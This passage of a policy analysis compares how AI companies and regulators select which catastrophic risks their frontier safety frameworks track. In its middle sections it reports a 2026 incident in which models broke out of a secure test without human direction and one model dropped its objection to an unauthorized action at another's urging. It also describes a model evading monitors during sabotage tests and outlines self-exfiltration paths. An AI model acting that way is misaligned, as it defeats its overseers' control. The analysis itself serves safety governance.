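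Mowshowitz argues that the measure of pace would give warning far too late. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in only four weeks. If the "several months" for which this pace must last means twelve weeks, three such steps would have happened before OpenAI confirmed it. They would have taken about 60 weeks at the speed of 2024. He thinks four steps are more likely, because the models produced along the way could speed up the work further. OpenAI calls this measure a lagging indicator and expects the warning to come from the other indicator, a superhuman scientist, but that warning would also come very late.

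The tests are indirect as well. One that OpenAI used on Astra consists of 72 practical machine learning problems, many of them from public competitions. A model that does well on them is probably useful to researchers, but the thresholds concern how much it speeds up the whole company's research. That speedup also depends on which ideas the researchers try and how much computing power they have.

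### The decisions side by side

The table shows what OpenAI stated or clearly implied about each capability in April 2025. "No finding" means OpenAI published no judgment on that criterion.

| Capability | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | No finding | No finding | Apparently not | No finding | No finding | Removed |
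| Nuclear weapons | Doubtful, because of physical barriers | Not fully, outside classified settings | Yes, by implication | No finding | No finding | Research Category |
| Radiological weapons | No finding | No finding | Much less than nuclear | No finding | No finding | Research Category |
| Long-range autonomy | Threat model immature | No finding | No finding | No finding | No finding | Research Category |
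| Autonomous replication | Threat model immature | No finding | No finding | No finding | No finding | Research Category |
| Self-improvement | Yes | Yes, by implication | Yes, by implication | Yes | Potentially | Tracked Category |

OpenAI gave no finding in 18 of the 30 cells. It didn't need to fill them all, because failing any one criterion rules a capability out. But outsiders need to know which criterion a capability failed before they can argue for putting it back on the list. Even a close reader like Mowshowitz concluded that persuasion failed a different criterion from the one OpenAI's wording suggests.

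### How the list held up in 2026

The clearest test of the list was the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which OpenAI's models carried out without human direction, as Kahn and Forlini reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that current models could cause loss-of-control incidents.

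The incident closely resembles two dangers that OpenAI had decided not to track. OpenAI's definition of Long-range Autonomy lists a cyberattack without human direction as an example, and its definition of Undermining Safeguards covers models that act against their controls. OpenAI had called the threat model for autonomy immature fifteen months before its own models demonstrated much of it.

Tracking these capabilities would probably not have prevented the break-in. The main model involved was for internal research, while the framework mostly covers models OpenAI plans to release. OpenAI also found that it had not used safeguards it already had. In later tests, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. Like those safeguards, OpenAI's current monitoring doesn't depend on adding a category to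 the list, and it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

Making autonomy a Tracked Category might have helped less directly, because OpenAI would have had to decide beforehand what level of ability should cause alarm and who should hear about it. An OpenAI team had seen signs of the behavior in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand how significant it was. Even with tracking, OpenAI might have missed the signs, as it did in cybersecurity, which it was tracking.

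The incident is stronger evidence against OpenAI's reason for leaving autonomy off the list. It's hard to call a threat model immature after models have carried out most of its steps. The harm was far from severe by OpenAI's definition, so the incident doesn't prove that autonomy meets the severity criterion. But the path from an unsupervised model to a serious cyberattack is now much easier to describe than in April 2025.

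Undermining Safeguards has also become easier to test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. The model was following instructions, and OpenAI found it generally less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. Still, OpenAI can now measure the ability well enough to compare models, which meets much of the measurability criterion.

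OpenAI has responded by treating autonomy as part of cybersecurity. Its threat model for Astra includes harmful cyber actions that the model starts itself, with no malicious user involved. OpenAI also cited the model's "ability to act autonomously", along with its cyber skills, as a reason the framework required safeguards even for internal use. This approach works well for a model that is dangerous because it can hack, but less well for one that gets money and access by deceiving people. That threat combines autonomy with persuasion, and OpenAI tracks neither.

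The break-in is also a small piece of evidence about persuasion. OpenAI found that some of its models had adopted goals from one another, and that one dropped its objection to an unauthorized action after another told it to go ahead. This looks more like misplaced trust than skilled persuasion, but it supports Mowshowitz's point that AI systems can be persuaded, as people can.

### What the newer framework changed

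OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These cover persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and autonomy, the three areas that lost their tracked status in April 2025. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the new list does not change the Tracked Categories.

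OpenAI covers loss of control in more depth. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and sets three tiers based on a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorized action. In the second tier, a model can reliably evade many kinds of detection. In the third, it can gather resources and expand its operations while people actively try to stop it, which is close to what the Preparedness Framework calls autonomous replication. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. Even so, they define levels for abilities that had no threshold in April 2025.

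OpenAI has brought back harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, but has set no tiers for it. Its treatment of nuclear and radiological weapons hasn't changed. They fall under the weapons heading, but the two upper tiers describe only biological and chemical threats, and OpenAI repeats its argument about classified information almost word for word.

OpenAI may still change the tracked list, but it didn't mention moving any category when it announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

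## Do developers and laws with other selection rules reach different lists?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft don't use Meta's or OpenAI's criteria to choose which risks to track, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have written their own rules. The lists are still similar, which suggests that the criteria don't make a great difference. All of them include biological and chemical weapons, and nearly all include cyberattacks. They differ mostly over manipulation and loss of control.

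### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind builds the list in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) in two steps. It first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm. It then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm through one of those paths, and calls this a Critical Capability Level. If a model reaches such a level, Google DeepMind must make a safety case before releasing it to the public.

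The first step resembles OpenAI's plausibility criterion, but the word "main" adds a rough judgment of likelihood. Google DeepMind chose the areas where its early research suggested serious risks were most likely to arise. It doesn't require a risk to be measurable, immediate or permanent. Novelty matters only when the company sets a threshold, which for misuse depends on how much expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. That wording would cover the trained biologists in the earlier example, whose chance of making a weapon triples with a model's help, whereas OpenAI's net-new criterion, on a strict reading, would not.

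Google DeepMind's rule leads it to track four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions).

Under Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation, a model qualifies if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably result in severe harm. Google DeepMind thinks this harm would develop more slowly than harm from other kinds of misuse, and that society could defend itself. OpenAI made a similar point about society-wide solutions when it removed persuasion from its list. Google DeepMind kept manipulation on its list and used the point only to argue against very expensive protection for the model's weights. It recommended the same level of security for manipulation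 as for weapons and cyberattacks.

Google DeepMind calls this threshold exploratory and expects that it may change substantially. The company tests for the capability, partly through studies with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

For loss of control, Google DeepMind looks at whether a model understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight. A model reaches the threshold when the company can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. The company then periodically assesses the risk, including from using the model for sensitive work inside Google. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

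This threshold belongs to a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, which Google DeepMind introduced in version 3.1 for harm that is significant but not severe. (OpenAI uses "tracked" for its top tier.) The previous September, Google DeepMind (2025) had narrowed its critical levels to the threats that need the strictest governance. The new tier covers some less serious dangers, including smaller chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Google DeepMind gives no figures for "significant" or "severe", so outsiders can't tell where significant harm becomes severe.

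Google DeepMind covers severe harm from misalignment under AI research, which has two critical levels. A model reaches the lower level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the higher level if it can do the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google DeepMind lists these abilities because they could weaken society's ability to manage AI risks in general. OpenAI describes its Research Categories similarly, as capabilities that do no direct harm but could weaken safeguards.

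Google DeepMind's looser rule lets it include dangers that OpenAI's criteria exclude, but it also gives critics fewer specific grounds for challenging the list. Someone who thinks OpenAI was wrong about persuasion can argue that the harm would be irremediable, whereas someone who wants Google DeepMind to add a risk can only argue that it is one of the "main" ones. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an outside analysis, welcomes the new tier but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

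### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8 and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons.
- A model can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
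- An organization relies heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- A model can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". This threshold is probably much higher than OpenAI's, since an attack that killed 5,000 people would be severe by OpenAI's definition but would not necessarily destabilize global systems.

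The policy requires Anthropic to explain its selection criteria in each Risk Report but doesn't set out any itself. The company issues these public assessments every three to six months. In the first, *Risk Report* (2026) from February, it considers both how much harm a threat could do and how likely the harm is.

Anthropic gives priority to sabotage, an indirect danger, when it could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. If the other threats create a 2% chance of catastrophe, a 50% increase would bring it to 3%. Anthropic therefore considers the expected harm from sabotage at this threshold about half as large as that from the other threats. OpenAI's criteria don't provide a way to make this comparison.

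Anthropic also chose sabotage partly because working on it would give the company early experience with problems it expects to face later. This is a sensible reason to start work on a risk, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the risk is. Neither Meta nor OpenAI has an equivalent criterion.

Anthropic addresses loss of control mainly through its sabotage threshold. Whether a model meets the threshold depends on how people use it as well as what it can do, so the same model could meet it at an AI company that lets it write critical code but not at a company that uses it to answer customers' emails. The paths to harm that Anthropic considers include a model copying itself out of the company and operating independently, corrupting the training data of its successors, or distorting decisions inside a government.

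Anthropic has no separate threshold for manipulation. It considers manipulation as a means of sabotage, for example if a model manipulated the people who decide how to train its successor. The company relies on its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society to address cases where a person uses a model to manipulate voters.

The omission of cyberattacks is more surprising. In December 2025, METR still listed cyber operations among the threats that Anthropic's policy covered, but the 2026 policy has no threshold for them. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz calls it odd to leave them out of the core threats. He understands the argument that cyberattacks aren't catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice. Anthropic does much of that work outside the policy, for example by searching for software flaws and testing models' cryptographic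 abilities.

Anthropic also keeps a risk on its list even if it is hard to measure. Its threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but it currently evaluates only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Even for AI research, Anthropic revised its definition in April and again in July 2026. It now looks for a doubling of the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automation, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A developer that strictly applied OpenAI's measurability criterion might have moved the risk to a Research Category.

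Listing a risk has different consequences for Anthropic than for OpenAI. Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to meet the industry standard alone. It commits to delaying a highly capable model when it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or when all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match. Listing a risk that it can't yet control is therefore less of a burden for Anthropic, because the listing doesn't automatically oblige the company to stop.

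### Microsoft

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, covers capabilities that the company thinks could emerge in the short to medium term and threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. This time limit resembles Karnofsky's condition that a capability might emerge relatively soon. Neither Meta nor OpenAI adopted that condition.

As of December 2025, Microsoft's list had three entries, according to METR: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy, including AI research. Microsoft first looks for early signs that a model has one of these capabilities. If it finds them, it assesses the model more closely and rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. It describes these levels in words rather than numbers because methods for assessing frontier AI are still developing.

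Microsoft lists neither manipulation nor loss of control. But it does track autonomy, the ability to work for long without help, which a model would probably need to escape human control. Two months after Microsoft published its framework, OpenAI considered the threat model for autonomy too immature for its own tracked list.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply. Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, and Meta announced it would not.

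Companies that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They can't drop any of these for failing a criterion. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

To decide which of these other risks are systemic, they consider two sets of characteristics. The first set contains three essential characteristics, all required by the AI Act's definition: the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the European market, and its effects can spread widely through the products and services built on a model.

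Six others only contribute to the case:

- The risk grows with a model's capabilities.
- It grows with the number of people or businesses that use the model.
- It can develop faster than people can respond.
- It can set off or worsen other risks.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

Under the Code, a risk doesn't need every contributing characteristic. Speed and irreversibility, which Meta and OpenAI combine into a requirement, are only two of several considerations, so a slow, repairable harm could still qualify if it reached enough people. This makes the Code better suited than California's law to harms like those of the hypothetical chatbot that causes 1,000 separate deaths a year among a billion users.

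The Code also requires measurability, but only after a company has identified a systemic risk. As METR quotes it, the company must then define measurable tiers for that risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. OpenAI instead makes measurability a condition for tracking a risk. The Code's approach removes the incentive to neglect an awkward test, though a company under pressure to produce tiers may choose ones that measure the wrong thing.

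### California's SB 53

SB 53 specifies which harms count rather than giving developers characteristics to look for. A harm counts only if a model gives expert-level help with certain weapons, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. California's list therefore includes loss of control but not manipulation. A model that deceived people out of their savings by itself could count under theft if the losses were large enough and arose from a single incident, but a model that helped a campaign mislead voters would not count. The Hugging Face break-in resembles both an unsupervised cyberattack and an evasion of control, although the damage was far below the legal threshold.

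The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model didn't contribute materially. A third exclusion, for public information, works much like a novelty criterion. If a model repeats a procedure that anyone can find in a textbook, the risk doesn't count.

This third exclusion applies only if a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) offers substantially the same information. As in Meta's second version, other AI models don't count as existing tools, so a developer can't claim the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This prevents some of the risk creep described earlier, but not all of it, because someone could post a chatbot's answer on an ordinary website, and the information would then arguably be public.

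California's law leaves much of the selection to developers. It requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. It doesn't specify which capabilities to test or where to set the thresholds.

### OpenAI's second list

OpenAI now has one list based on its own criteria, in the Preparedness Framework, and another based on the law's, in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28 to meet its legal obligations.

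OpenAI describes its holistic risk assessment in similar words in both documents. In the newer one, it adds the European Commission to the bodies whose advice it may use and doesn't mention the five criteria. The process then leads to the four risks in the European Code.

The definitions also come largely from the two laws. OpenAI describes weapons and cyberattacks in nearly the same words as the Code. Its definition of loss of control takes from the Code the idea that humans can't direct, modify or shut down a model, and from California's law the references to evading control and to murder, assault, extortion and theft.

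OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four risks. It does not yet do so for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and has set no tiers, which is hard to reconcile with the Code's requirement for measurable tiers. Google DeepMind also calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, but it has described a level of ability that would require action.

OpenAI says it won't release a model if the remaining risk in any of the new list's four areas is unacceptable. In principle, a model's power to manipulate people could therefore delay a release, as it could before April 2025. But without a tier or an estimate of the risk, OpenAI couldn't use a test result to determine that a model had become too dangerous.

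The list of capabilities that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework is narrower than the one European rules require. OpenAI describes the framework as including practices that go beyond current law, which may be true of its safeguards.

### The lists side by side

| Document | Biological and chemical | Nuclear and radiological | Cyberattacks | AI research or self-improvement | Manipulation | Loss of control |
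|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Yes | Research Category | Yes | Yes | No | Parts of it, in Research Categories |
| Meta, second version (2026) | Yes | Not on the main list | Yes | Not separately | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, exploratory | Yes, mostly in the lower tier |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, as sabotage |
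| Microsoft (as of December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under autonomy | No | Only autonomy |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a cause of loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes, without human oversight | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Yes | Yes, but without tiers | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes, exploratory and without tiers | Yes, mostly exploratory |

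Legal duty best explains which documents list manipulation. Apart from the Code, only two do, and both come from companies that signed the Code. Google DeepMind added manipulation in September 2025, about ten weeks after the Code appeared, and OpenAI listed it again thirteen months after removing persuasion. The timing doesn't prove that the Code caused either decision. OpenAI provides the most informative comparison in the table because it applied two selection rules to the same models and got different lists.

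Selection rules help explain what each company did with manipulation after that. Google DeepMind could add it to its main framework because manipulation met every condition in the company's rule. OpenAI had already judged that persuasion didn't meet its criteria, so to cover manipulation it would have had to change the criteria, reverse its judgment or write a separate document. Anthropic also signed the Code, but it limits its policy to the risks it considers most important and handles other legal requirements separately.

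The same division probably explains why Anthropic leaves cyberattacks off its own list. It defines catastrophe so strictly that even a very costly attack might not qualify. The separate framework that Anthropic published for California's law in December 2025 does cover cyberattacks. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a longer list when the law sets the scope.

In other cases, companies made the same decision under different rules. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication. In October 2024, the company replaced that threshold with a "checkpoint", which calls only for further evaluation and faster preparation, because it no longer thought the abilities it had described needed the stronger safeguards. OpenAI made replication a Research Category six months later because its threat model was immature. Both companies also stopped setting thresholds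 for nuclear and radiological weapons, while Google DeepMind and Microsoft still group these weapons with biological and chemical ones.

Biological and chemical weapons are strong candidates under every rule described here, but the agreement on them doesn't prove that any reasonable rule would select them, because the lists aren't independent. Google DeepMind cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies among the work that informed its framework, OpenAI credits METR's original proposal, and lawmakers wrote their rules after companies had published several lists.

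A company's products have more influence on its list among smaller developers. Magic, which builds AI for programming, lists cyberattacks, AI research and autonomous replication, and includes biological weapons only as a potential threat, according to METR. Cohere concentrates on risks such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. NVIDIA chooses risk categories partly by a model's intended use, and includes large-scale discrimination among its possible risks.

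Products explain much less about the differences among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, because all three sell general-purpose models that can write code and answer questions about biology. How a company uses its own models may matter more. Anthropic relies heavily on Claude to write code and generate data, so a model that sabotaged this work could affect the safety of later models. That gives Anthropic a practical reason to track sabotage, whatever selection rule it uses.

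## Must a risk meet every criterion, and would two assessors agree?

OpenAI's rule excludes a risk that fails any one of its five criteria, and Meta applies its four criteria in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also interprets OpenAI's rule as requiring all five. Applying OpenAI's rule takes five separate judgments, and an assessor can get any of them wrong.

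### What requiring all five does

Suppose a risk meets all five criteria, and an assessor judges each criterion correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the assessor would wrongly leave the risk off the list 41% of the time. To admit such risks 90% of the time, the assessor would need to judge each criterion correctly roughly 98% of the time.

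Two assessors with this accuracy who worked separately would agree on any single criterion 82% of the time, but they would agree on whether to track the risk only 52% of the time. Both would decide to track it 35% of the time, and both would reject it 17% of the time.

The errors are probably not independent. OpenAI's plausibility and severity criteria both depend on the threat model, so an assessor who misunderstands the threat may get both wrong. When errors occur together, they wrongly exclude the risk less often, because one error is enough to exclude it. If the assessor always got either everything right or everything wrong, the rule would admit the risk 90% of the time. If the assessor instead had a 5% chance of misunderstanding the threat and getting everything wrong, and the remaining errors were independent, the rule would admit the risk about 72% of the time.

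Errors can also tend to occur separately, which lowers the result below 59%. If no two errors ever coincided, the rule would admit the risk only half the time. Errors could occur separately because the way an assessor describes a harm affects several criteria. An assessor who describes it broadly, as theft over the internet, will find it severe but not new. One who describes it narrowly, as a single criminal running thousands of fake romances at once, will find it new but perhaps not severe.

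Agreement is also less reassuring when two assessors work at the same company and start from the same threat model, because a shared mistake may explain why they agree.

Broad areas qualify more easily under OpenAI's rule, because one qualifying risk makes the whole area a Tracked Category. If an area contains three qualifying risks and the errors are independent, the area has a 93% chance of being tracked. Splitting a broad area into narrower ones, as OpenAI did with model autonomy, can therefore make each part less likely to qualify.

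### Other ways to combine the criteria

One alternative is to admit a risk that meets any four of the five criteria. Another is to require plausibility, severity and at least two of the other three. The table shows how often each rule would admit a risk if the assessor were right about each criterion 90% of the time and the errors were independent.

| What is true of the risk | All five required | Any four | Plausible, severe and two others |
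|---|---|---|---|
| It meets all five criteria | 59% | 92% | 79% |
| It fails only measurability, novelty, or speed and permanence | 7% | 69% | 67% |
| It fails only plausibility or severity | 7% | 69% | 9% |

Requiring only four of the five criteria would miss far fewer of the risks that meet all five, but it would make the list much longer. Suppose a developer considers 10 risks that meet all five criteria and 30 that fail exactly one, and its assessors sometimes misjudge a criterion. If it requires all five, it tracks about 8 risks, 6 of which qualify. If it accepts any four, it tracks about 30, of which 9 meet all five. The looser rule is better only if missing a risk that meets all five is more than about six times as bad as tracking one that doesn't. That may well be true for a harm that could kill thousands of people, but a list of 30 would also leave the developer's specialists less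 time for each risk.

A larger problem with "any four" is that it treats all the criteria as equally important. It would admit a trivial harm, or one with no believable way of happening. Requiring both plausibility and severity mostly avoids this, and would still usually admit a severe danger that nobody can yet measure well. The EU Code of Practice similarly treats some characteristics as essential and others as only contributing to the case.

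A weighted score would let strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. Suppose an assessor scores each criterion from 0 to 10 and admits any risk with at least 35 points out of 50. A danger that could kill millions but is hard to test for might score 6 for plausibility, 3 for measurability, 10 for severity, 8 for novelty and 10 for irremediability, a total of 37. A new kind of instant spam might score 9, 10, 2, 7 and 9 on the same criteria, which is also 37. If severity counted twice and the pass mark stayed at 70%, or 42 out of 60, the first would pass with 47 and the second would fail with 39. A weighted score is therefore more likely than a rule requiring every criterion to admit minor risks that score well on everything else, and whoever chooses the weights can decide the close cases.

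A developer could instead rank risks by expected loss and track those at the top. This would include frequent, moderate harms that OpenAI's severity criterion excludes, but the order would depend on probabilities that nobody knows well. For the earlier five-step attack that would kill 10,000 people, raising the guess for each step's chance of success from 30% to 70% raises the expected loss from 24 deaths per attempt to about 1,700. That could move the risk from the bottom of the list to the top. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that none of the 12 companies they studied published probability or severity scores for its risk models, so outsiders couldn't check such a ranking.

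A second tier makes the strict rule less likely to exclude a qualifying risk altogether. If the assessor in the first example sent every risk that seemed to meet exactly four criteria to a Research Category, a qualifying risk would have a 59% chance of full tracking, a 33% chance of further study and an 8% chance of neither. A second tier can also include risks that don't meet the main criteria. Meta uses its second tier to study whether people could gradually become unable to oversee AI systems because they depend on them, although it generally leaves gradual harms to other safety processes.

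Companies become more likely to leave a dangerous capability in the second tier for too long, because they can point to their research to show that they take the danger seriously without having to set a threshold. OpenAI also doesn't send every capability that narrowly fails the criteria to a Research Category, so a capability can still end up in neither tier.

### Do large-scale scams meet Meta's criteria?

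Two assessors who make no careless errors could still disagree about what a criterion means. One test case comes from Meta's second version, which lists among its catastrophic outcomes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". In Meta's scenario, AI automates work such as choosing victims, winning their trust and moving the money, much more cheaply or quickly than would be feasible without frontier AI. The abilities it might need include managing tens of thousands of realistic accounts and laundering money while adapting to banks' controls.

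The outcome can meet the novelty criterion even though scams are old, because under Meta's definition an outcome can be new in its scale or cost. An operation that ran tens of thousands of convincing accounts with very few people could be new in both ways. It is harder to show that the harm would be immediate or beyond repair.

The strongest argument for including scams is that slow preparation can lead to a sudden loss. Suppose an AI system spent three months winning the trust of a million people, then took an average of $20,000 from each in the same week. They would lose $20 billion before banks saw a pattern of losses that might have warned them. The three months would be preparation, like the time a terrorist spends making a weapon, so the harm would still be sudden. If the system then laundered the money successfully, most victims would never get it back, so the harm would also be permanent.

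However, Meta's scenario describes "scam flows" and doesn't mention a coordinated theft. The phrase suggests a continuing operation whose losses build up gradually, giving others time to respond. Meta could answer that each victim feels the loss at once, but that is true of any theft, so the criterion would exclude very little if read that way.

The looser reading would also make it harder to leave out other risks. If an AI campaign misled enough voters to change an election, people would feel the effect when the winner took office and might be unable to reverse it for years. Yet Meta doesn't list manipulation as a catastrophic outcome. It may think manipulation fails a different criterion, but it doesn't explain which one in its framework. A strict reading would provide an obvious reason to exclude manipulation, but it would also exclude scams, which Meta lists.

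Meta's testing plans raise a similar doubt about plausibility, which requires a scenario that Meta can simulate. For its other two cyber outcomes, Meta begins with simple hacking challenges and gives each model ten attempts. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower. For scams, it plans to ask experts what currently limits criminals, then design tests of whether AI could remove those limits. This is a reasonable start, but it leaves the simulation for later.

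The stricter reading fits Meta's text better. Meta says it may remove outcomes that no longer meet its criteria, but it kept this one in April 2026 and arguably made it easier to reach. The first version referred to "widespread economic damage", according to Stelling and colleagues, while the second says "significant financial loss". Meta also has a practical reason to watch for scams, because criminals use services like Facebook and WhatsApp to find victims. Tracking scams is probably sensible, but another company could apply the same criteria carefully and leave scams out.

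### Who decides what OpenAI tracks

OpenAI changes its list much as it approves a release. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the CEO, or someone the CEO designates, decides. Under OpenAI's framework, that person also appoints the group's members and chair and is responsible for providing the resources for the work. Members serve one-year terms, and the same person can reappoint them.

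Oversight by the board's Safety and Security Committee is a real check, but it probably works better for releases than for the choice of categories. The committee can review a release using reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, but a decision to leave a capability off the list may not prompt a review. The people who choose the categories also have an interest in the outcome, since adding one could later delay their own products.

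The framework's wording also gives OpenAI some discretion. Read alone, the phrase "may decide to monitor" would allow OpenAI to leave a dangerous capability out of both kinds of category. But the next paragraph says that OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category "if" it creates a risk that meets the five criteria, which sounds automatic. The two passages are consistent if OpenAI must track a capability that meets all five criteria and has a choice only about the others. Even on that reading, OpenAI judges whether a capability meets the criteria, so it must track one only after concluding that it does.

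OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning internally. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. It doesn't promise to publish its reasons for leaving a capability off the list, even in its reports on major releases. It commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, but not to publishing its conclusions if it makes no changes.

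OpenAI can explain a decision quickly when it chooses to, as it did in its first announcement about Astra, but that decision was about a threshold in an existing category.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. Engadget corrected its article and apologized.

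The Next Web also added OpenAI's denial to its article. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, but that the two sides agree that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity. They mainly dispute whether this means the team no longer exists.

The division of work affects the choice of risks more than the team's name does. OpenAI told both outlets that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. These are the three Tracked Categories. OpenAI didn't mention anyone responsible for Research Categories or for finding new risks, a job it gave the preparedness team in 2023. Other staff may do that work, but if each leader is responsible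 only for a category already on the list, nobody has a clear duty to argue for adding another.

### Does the framework guarantee anything?

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue that OpenAI's framework doesn't firmly require any safety measure. They examined its wording using a method that distinguishes between actions a document allows, encourages, requests or demands. They also compared the framework with 24 kinds of AI risk in a catalog maintained at MIT.

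They found that the framework requests tests for some risks in only three of the 24 kinds of risk, and that it requires none, because the CEO can bypass both the tests and the advisory group's recommendations. They also object to three of the selection criteria, because a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or either instantaneous or irremediable. This supports requiring only plausibility and severity.

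The count of three out of 24 is weaker evidence that OpenAI chose badly. The catalog includes problems such as AI systems that work less well for some groups of people, which can be serious but still fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A framework for the worst risks should cover only a minority of the catalog's entries.

Coggins and colleagues also claim that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to release models with medium capabilities, because it no longer includes a medium level. "Allows" would be more accurate, since OpenAI removed the level on the grounds that it had played no practical role.

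Their main conclusion is right in a narrow sense, because a voluntary policy that a company can change or override doesn't guarantee anything. But almost any voluntary policy would fail this test, so it doesn't help much in telling a strict framework from a lax one. OpenAI's framework has also affected what the company does, as the restrictions on Astra showed.

If a large developer violates its own published framework, California can now fine it up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines may do little to enforce the five criteria, because the criteria don't appear in the separate framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with the state's law.

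### How SaferAI scored twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, compared companies in more detail by scoring 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governing the process. One or more researchers first scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others reviewed the results. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

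The score for identifying risks covers how well a company chooses among known risks, looks for unknown ones, and models how harm could occur.

| Company | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 34% |
| Meta | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 16% |
| G42 | 17% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 11% |
| Amazon | 11% | 18% |
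| Microsoft | 7% | 18% |
| Naver | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 18% |

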